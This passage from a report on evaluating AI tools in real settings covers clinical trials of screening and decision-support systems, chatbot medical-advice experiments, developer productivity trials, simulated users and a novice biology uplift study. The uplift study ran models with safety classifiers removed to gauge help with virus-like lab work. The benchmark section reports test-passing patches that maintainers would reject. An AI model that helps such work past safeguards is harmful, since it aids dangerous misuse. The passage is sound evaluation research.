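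At first, the study's rules required clinics to refer every patient with an ungradable photograph to an eye specialist. For a patient with healthy eyes, that could mean a day's travel, lost wages and needless worry. The team reduced this harm without changing the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the rules so that specialists first checked the photograph and the patient's records.

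Google's earlier dataset could not have revealed the problem because it contained only gradable photographs. Reweighting the results would not have helped, because none of them came from ungradable photographs.

Accuracy in the clinics was good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported on 7,651 patients whom nine Thai primary care sites screened between December 2018 and March 2020. This was probably the trial that Beede's fieldwork accompanied. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists who checked its work caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

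The system was accurate but awkward to use in some clinics. The accuracy study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. It also had no comparison group without the system, so it could not show whether more patients got treatment in time. Hospital staff who read only the accuracy figures would not have known to check their lighting and internet connection.

### What DECIDE-AI asks for

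DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting small, early studies of AI tools in live care. Its makers consulted 151 experts and published it in May 2022. Its checklist has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists DECIDE-AI's four concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.

Most accuracy studies leave out the clinicians who would use the tool. Researchers testing a tool in care should report how they recruited its users, how experienced those users were and how much training they received. They should also report how often people used the tool, how often they disagreed with it and why, and how their performance changed with practice. Readers can then see, for example, that a result may not apply to an ordinary clinic because the only users were a few enthusiasts who had helped design the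 tool.

Under the checklist's workflow items, studies should report when in the visit the tool gives its output, who makes the final decision and whether the tool changed the usual steps of care. Studies should also record errors by the software, the equipment and the users, with their causes and possible effects on patients. If the developers changed the tool partway through, the study report should give the date, the reason and any change in results. In the Thai study, these items would cover the bad photographs, the slow uploads and the new rule for referrals.

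DECIDE-AI is useful in practice because researchers who know they must report disagreements and workarounds have to plan to record them. It doesn't set a minimum performance for tools, so a study can follow it fully and still show that a tool is useless.

Early studies have often omitted this information. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 early studies of AI for glaucoma, another eye disease. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. The low score suggests that readers lacked this information, but not necessarily that researchers ignored the guideline, because nine of the 19 studies appeared before it did.

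### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can separate a tool's effect from everything else that changes in a clinic, because chance decides who gets the tool. Without randomisation, even a well-run live study usually cannot do this. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) found 54 randomised trials of AI in care. Forty had positive results, nine were neutral, four were mixed and one was negative. The full record may be less positive, because researchers are often slower to publish disappointing trials. No two of the trials tested the same system in the same clinical context, so none had been repeated.

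The largest trial of AI in cancer screening took place in Sweden. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

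| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the 12% as a reduction caused by AI. The researchers said the trial was too small to show superiority, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

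The rise in sensitivity came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups' true rates nearly equal. Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later. Others might never have caused illness, in which case finding them did not help the women. The next screening round should help to settle this, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI support mainly finds them earlier.

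The saving in labour is clearer. An earlier report from the trial found that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which matters where radiologists are scarce. Together with the unchanged specificity, this is a good case for adopting the method in similar programmes. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so results elsewhere may differ. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, has called for continuous monitoring as regions introduce it.

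### How Penda Health changed AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes.

The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when the officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team scored 100 of the tool's answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 85 a 4 or a 5 and found none harmful (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). But officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

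Penda rebuilt the tool so that it checked every visit automatically. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant there was advice, and a red pop-up required the officer to read a warning before continuing. Penda's clinical staff tried to make the tool fail before the launch, and tests with users led to changes in many details.

For example, Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable retracting it, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the officer finished each part of the notes. An early design showed nothing when the check found no problems, and officers sat waiting for a possible warning until Penda added the green tick. The model also raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. These alerts were reasonable, but officers could not have met the standard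 without changing how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed it.

In January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Staff who watched the officers work found that answers arrived too slowly. The delay grew with the number of simultaneous requests, so it had not appeared before launch. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

For the other officers, the tool ran without showing its warnings, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, which meant officers who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them. Penda responded by coaching officers, having a respected colleague at each clinic promote the tool, and showing officers how their personal scores compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers who saw the warnings and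 stayed at about 40% among the others.

### Fewer errors on paper

The study covered 39,849 visits. 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. The reported figures imply that treatment errors were still very common, occurring in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

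In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that chance could explain. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the later improvement. That is plausible, but the engineers had also made the tool faster and the officers had gained practice, and the study could not separate these causes.

The doctors judged only the written notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. Pairs of doctors also agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error. Two AI judges' ratings showed a larger benefit than the doctors' did, with 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because officers had been revising their notes to meet one language model's criteria, and another model may apply similar criteria. OpenAI funded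 the study and took part in the analysis.

The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. For a clinic with a full waiting room, an extra three minutes per patient is a serious concern for operational suitability.

Patients in the two groups reported similar results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also an unreliable measure of the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

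In the silent half of the study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer without the tool and later died. The hidden system had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but nobody can know whether a visible warning would have saved the patient. An infant also died in the group with the tool, early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Anyone planning a silent trial should decide beforehand whether somebody will watch the hidden output for emergencies. Intervening may save a life, though it slightly weakens the comparison.

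### The randomised trial at Penda

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial that began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

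Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the other group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with the tool and 401 saw officers without it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

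The records improved again. Reviewers of 2,000 visits more often approved of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used AI Consult. But the researchers found no clear change in antibiotic prescribing for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

The officers' response to warnings may partly explain why better advice had so little effect. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, so officers had less encouragement to use it than Penda had given in the earlier study.

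Some officers in the trial's comparison group may also have already learned from the tool. In the first study, officers with AI Consult gradually made fewer of the mistakes that triggered red alerts. If the comparison officers kept this improvement during the trial, the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect on such a rare outcome. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. A large short-term benefit is unlikely given these results, though a small one is still possible. The results show no sign of serious harm, but the trial could easily have missed a rare one.

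AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. A clinic might reasonably keep using such a cheap tool to improve its records, as long as it does not tell patients that the tool will help them recover faster.

### Approving updates in advance

GPT-4o was no longer the newest model when the trial appeared, and a clinic that replaces it has a partly untested tool. Regulators face the same problem with every AI product that its maker keeps improving. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these products as medical devices, and a maker normally needs new permission for a significant change. That process is slow for software that makers retrain every few months.

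In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the changes the maker intends, along with their benefits and risks. It also describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. The maker can release an update that meets the plan without applying again.

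Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic retinopathy. Its plan might let it release a version retrained for a new camera if that version catches at least 90% of cases in 2,000 photographs from clinics that supplied no training data. The company could not use the plan to add glaucoma detection, because that would give the software a new purpose.

A plan can prevent only the failures its tests can reveal. If all 2,000 test photographs are gradable, a new version could pass the test and then reject twice as many photographs as the old version in real clinics. A better plan would also limit the share of rejected photographs and require the new version to run silently beside the old one for a few weeks.

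In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics to use, where the data should come from, what should trigger a closer look and how users affect the results. These questions matter because a device can get worse without any update when its patients or users change, but the request does not require anyone to monitor devices.

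### Are trials too slow?

The Swedish researchers enrolled their first patient in April 2021 and published the full results almost five years later. Language models change much faster. Agweyu and colleagues call their own findings a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. One objection to trials is therefore that they mostly measure products nobody will use again, and that patients may miss better ones while they wait.

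This is a strong objection to repeating a full trial for every update, but a weaker one to holding any trial. Much of what the Penda studies found was about the clinics rather than GPT-4o. Officers will probably dislike reversing a plan they have explained to a patient, whichever model advises them. A newer model may also not be better for the job. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and found that speed mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models.

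Trials can also be faster. The Penda trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks, but the journal accepted the paper more than ten months after enrollment ended. Publishing the results earlier would have saved more time than shortening the trial. A large clinic network may even be able to enroll 139,000 patients. The first Penda study gathered about 40,700 eligible visits by consenting patients in 11 weeks, a rate that would reach 139,000 in about nine months. The difficulty would be learning the patients' outcomes, given how few answered the telephone.

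Another way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner than health, such as errors in the notes. But the notes improved in both Penda studies, and neither study found a clear benefit to patients. Quick measures are useful for rejecting a bad update, but they are weak evidence that an update helps patients.

A clinic can instead routinely randomise the introduction of new models. It could run each new model silently, then give it to a random half of its officers while the others keep the previous version, and pool the patients' results over several updates. The pooled results would measure how well the clinic chooses and introduces models, a process that outlasts any single model. One harmful version could still go unnoticed among several good ones, so the clinic would also need to monitor each version separately.

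## Experiments with members of the public and software developers

Penda's clinical officers had years of training to help them judge AI advice. A person at home with a bad headache usually has no such training, and must decide alone what to tell a chatbot and whether to believe its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared how well three language models performed on their own with how well ordinary people performed using them.

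### Medical advice for people at home

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described the symptoms along with the person's life and medical history, so readers had to work out which details mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five courses of action was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

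Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

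| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition in a participant's chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

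People without a chatbot picked the right course of action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

### Where the right answer got lost

The results resemble the earlier hypothetical example of a chatbot whose users must supply the facts and then act on the answer. About a quarter of the correct diagnoses were lost because the models worked from what participants told them instead of from the full scenario. Others were lost after the model had answered, because participants ended up naming a relevant condition in at most about half of the chats in which the model mentioned one.

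The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants described the bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one of the two participants said the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The missing detail may explain the different advice, and a doctor would probably have asked about it.

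Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were on the lists, so participants did little better than picking suggestions at random.

The scoring rule probably exaggerated the drop from 95% to under 35%. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so the rule favoured longer lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, whereas a model that listed five or six would have had many more chances to name a correct one.

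Comparing how often people and models chose the right course of action is fairer, because everyone had to pick one option. The models alone were right 56% of the time on average, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time. Of the users' shortfall from a perfect score, roughly 44 points came from the models' own mistakes and at least 12 from having a person use the model. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users could be due to chance.

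The effect of the user is harder to separate from that of the interface, because all three groups had the same plain chat window. A chatbot that always asked when the pain began, where it was and how bad it was might have recovered much of the missing information from the same people. The researchers also replaced 98 participants after GPT-4o or Llama 3 failed to respond to them. That was reasonable in a study of conversations, but an operational test would have counted the missing responses as failures.

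The participants in the experiment were not ill. Real patients can feel their own symptoms and have a stronger reason to get the answer right than a £2.25 payment, though they may also be frightened. The net effect of these differences on the results is unclear.

The models' scores on exam questions did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a developer could not have used them to identify the scenarios where users would do badly. However, some scenarios had only six or ten matching questions, and scores based on so few are noisy,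 which would weaken any correlation.

Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than those without a chatbot to recommend language models for medical questions, even though their own results were no better. Software developers have similarly misjudged tools they use every day.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer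 could use AI.

Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
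| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore have taken about 119 minutes with it, while the developer would have estimated 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. The raw difference in average times was larger, at 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' forecasts, and the analysis corrected for that.

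Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Two of the five were the model's unreliable output and its lack of unwritten information about how each project worked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The size and complexity of the projects made both problems worse.

The other two explanations concern the users. These developers knew their code so well that AI could save them little time, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. They were also too optimistic. They were free to avoid the slowdown by ignoring the AI, but had no reason to while they believed it was helping.

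The interface probably mattered less. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and waiting for output took only 4% of developers' time. But the study had only 16 participants, too few to test any of these explanations firmly.

Measuring productivity by lines of code could have reversed the conclusion, because developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding who could use AI, then measuring how long it took to finish them to the project's usual standard.

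A year earlier, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which 96 Google engineers did the same complex task. It estimated that AI reduced the time they spent on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two results are compatible, because the Google engineers were assigned their task and so probably had less of the detailed knowledge that made AI redundant for the open-source developers. A company deciding whether to buy such a tool would learn more from a trial with its own staff and code than from either result.

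### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

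METR considers even these modest figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

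Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, so the true overall saving is 18.5%. If the developer withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from the experiment, it will measure a saving of only 10.6%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because the researchers can only randomise the tasks the developer submits.

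Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on it while an AI agent worked on another. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and most of these biases support that view because they would make the estimates too low.

Each alternative design has problems. If METR assigned each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, developers couldn't choose which tasks to withhold, but even more people would refuse to join. Higher pay might persuade them, but it would make the study more expensive.

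Surveys cost much less than experiments. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly mattered, the gain in speed would be a poor measure of the gain in value.

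These answers are probably too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

### Code that passes the tests

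The slowdown in METR's first trial was surprising because early-2025 models could fix about half the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. Part of the explanation may be how fixes are graded. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automatic grader runs tests on each proposed fix, or patch. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it.

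METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by five AI models without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of those, so METR treated 68% as the best achievable result. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

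After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, their scores were 35 points lower. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict about good patches from people and from models, which is hard to check, but the gap is large either way.

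This comparison involved no users and no interface. Both scores were for the same patches, so the gap came almost entirely from which outcome was measured. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, faults that are usually easier to correct. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many more of the failures were only about quality.

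The models also had just one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. A more useful measure for a project would be how much maintainer time it takes to make an AI patch acceptable.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not increase to match. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers requested changes more often.

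Suppose a code change used to take six hours to write and two to review. If an agent halves the writing time but adds an hour of review, the total falls from eight hours to six. A trial that times only the programmer would record a 50% saving, when the total saving is 25% and the reviewer has an extra hour of work.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The medical experiment used models from 2024, and METR's first developer trial used models from early 2025, so quoting either study's percentages as a description of current products would be a mistake.

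For developers, the objection is largely right. The second trial's estimates, the developers' reluctance to give up AI and the improvement in the tools all suggest that the slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) adds evidence that newer models help more than slightly older ones. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for training AI models. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

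The design also avoids the second trial's worst problems. Nobody had to work without AI, and everyone had the same task, so participants could not withhold one. However, the pilot cannot measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers a single task with an easily measured result, and speeding up a script involves little of the unwritten project knowledge that mattered in the first trial.

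Benchmark scores can be unreliable predictors of real work even when AI makes users faster. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The test measured the models' own work, not what Epoch's staff could do with their help, and a model that isn't good enough to replace an employee may still save one a lot of time. But it shows that even the best benchmark scores in late 2026 don't guarantee acceptable work.

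None of these newer studies tested how members of the public use a current chatbot for a medical problem. A model with more medical knowledge could improve very little at identifying relevant conditions, where the older models already scored about 95% on their own, but much more at choosing the course of action, where they were wrong almost half the time. Better follow-up questions might help even more, as in the earlier invented example, and so might a single clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark results will carry over to users, and only another experiment with people can show whether they do.

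### Simulated users

Developers cannot recruit 1,298 people for every new version of a model, so many ask another language model to play the user, which is fast and cheap. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients picked the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real participants did.

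The simulated patients were also too consistent. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten picked the right course of action or none did, whereas real participants given the same scenario and model differed from one another. The simulated patients' success only weakly predicted real participants' choice of action and was unrelated to whether those participants named a relevant condition.

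In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 tasks in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than the real people. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where a person might have complained. They also rated the service more highly.

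Many people in the medical experiment failed to give complete information at the start. A test with simulated users who do give it can therefore leave out one of the main causes of failure.

However, agents sometimes succeed more often with real users than with simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer, but it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. At a middle level, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39% with people.

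Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably luck. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so a few tasks may have looked harder than they were. Luck is a less likely explanation for the middle level, because 60% is close to the average for all the shopping tasks.

Errors in opposite directions nearly cancel out when averaged across the six levels. The agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers and 45% with American ones, but the typical error at a given level was 15 points. A developer who checked only the overall average would have trusted the simulation too much.

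The agent also succeeded on more tasks from white speakers of Standard American English (51%) than from Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, though the second group had only 22 people. In every age group, the simulated customers represented speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately than speakers of Standard American English.

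### Checking simulated users against real ones

Simulated users are good enough for finding many kinds of fault. If an agent cancels the wrong order for a simulated customer, the developer should fix it, even if real customers are less polite. Developers can also use simulated users to repeat old conversations after an update and check whether anything has broken. A test that finds no faults is much less informative, because simulated customers may never do the confusing things that real people do.

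Estimating how often real users will succeed takes a direct comparison. The tester gives a random sample of the tasks to people, uses the same agent and scoring rule for both, and compares the success rates separately for each level of difficulty and each important group of users. The usual measure is the average size of the gap:

error = Σ (share of tasks at the level) × |success with people − success with simulated users|

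The vertical bars take the absolute value of each gap, so overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel. Suppose half of the questions put to a benefits chatbot are simple and half are complicated. Simulated claimants succeed with 95% of the simple questions and 40% of the complicated ones, while real claimants succeed with 85% and 50%. Both groups average 67.5%, but the error is 10 points because their success rates differ by 10 points at each level. About 100 conversations with people at each level are enough to measure their success rate to within 10 points.

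The tester also needs to know how much groups of people differ from each other, since no simulation can be expected to match people more closely than that. Zhou and colleagues had three groups of people do the tasks, and by this measure the groups differed from one another by about 8 points. GPT-4o, playing the customer, differed from people by less than 10 points, so it was a reasonable substitute for estimating success rates on these tasks, while GPT-5.1 differed by 17 points.

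Zhou and colleagues also combine this error with measures of conversational behaviour and of the customers' ratings into a single score out of 100. GPT-5.1 scores 73.5 and GPT-4o scores 71.2, so a developer who chose between them by overall score would have picked the one that forecasts success less accurately. The more capable model was not reliably the more realistic customer, so a developer who upgrades the simulator has to check it again. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the model that played the customer could move the agent's score by 9 points.

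Both teams kept the agent the same and varied the customers, so developers cannot tell from their results whether tests with simulated users would correctly identify the better of two agents, which is a common reason for running them. Asking careful follow-up questions might not help an agent with simulated customers who volunteer everything, but might help it a lot with real ones. To find out, a developer would have to test at least two versions with both kinds of user and see whether the same version performs better with each.

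## Safety evaluations with realistic users

A developer with enough time could recruit real customers instead of simulating them, but safety evaluations often concern people it could never recruit, such as someone trying to make a biological weapon. Most of these evaluations therefore question the model directly, without human participants.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems. But experts wrote the test's questions in technical language. A novice has to work out what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and then do the work by hand. Some laboratory skills are hard to put into words, and people usually learn them by watching someone else.

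Testing without users can also miss harms, because specialists mostly look for dangers they already know about. Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs shared prompts for AI chat tools through an internal application. The department's inspector general found that 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical (VA OIG, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026). The count does not measure how often staff used them for real patients. But an evaluator who expected staff to use the tools only for paperwork would not have tested for the harms of clinical use.

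### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public uplift trial on hands-on biology compared novices with and without language models in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), mostly from the research organisation Active Site, reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

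The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone, with language models, email and messaging blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help someone who had got past those filters.

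Participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, where staff trained them only in safety. Their five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
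|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but they probably helped with cell culture, one of the core tasks. The difference across all participants narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. That group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

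The trial was too small for such difficult work. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rate without models was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. By the standard formula, a 90% chance would have required roughly 440 people in each group, all working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

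The researchers also combined all five tasks in one analysis and estimated that models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful at this work, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

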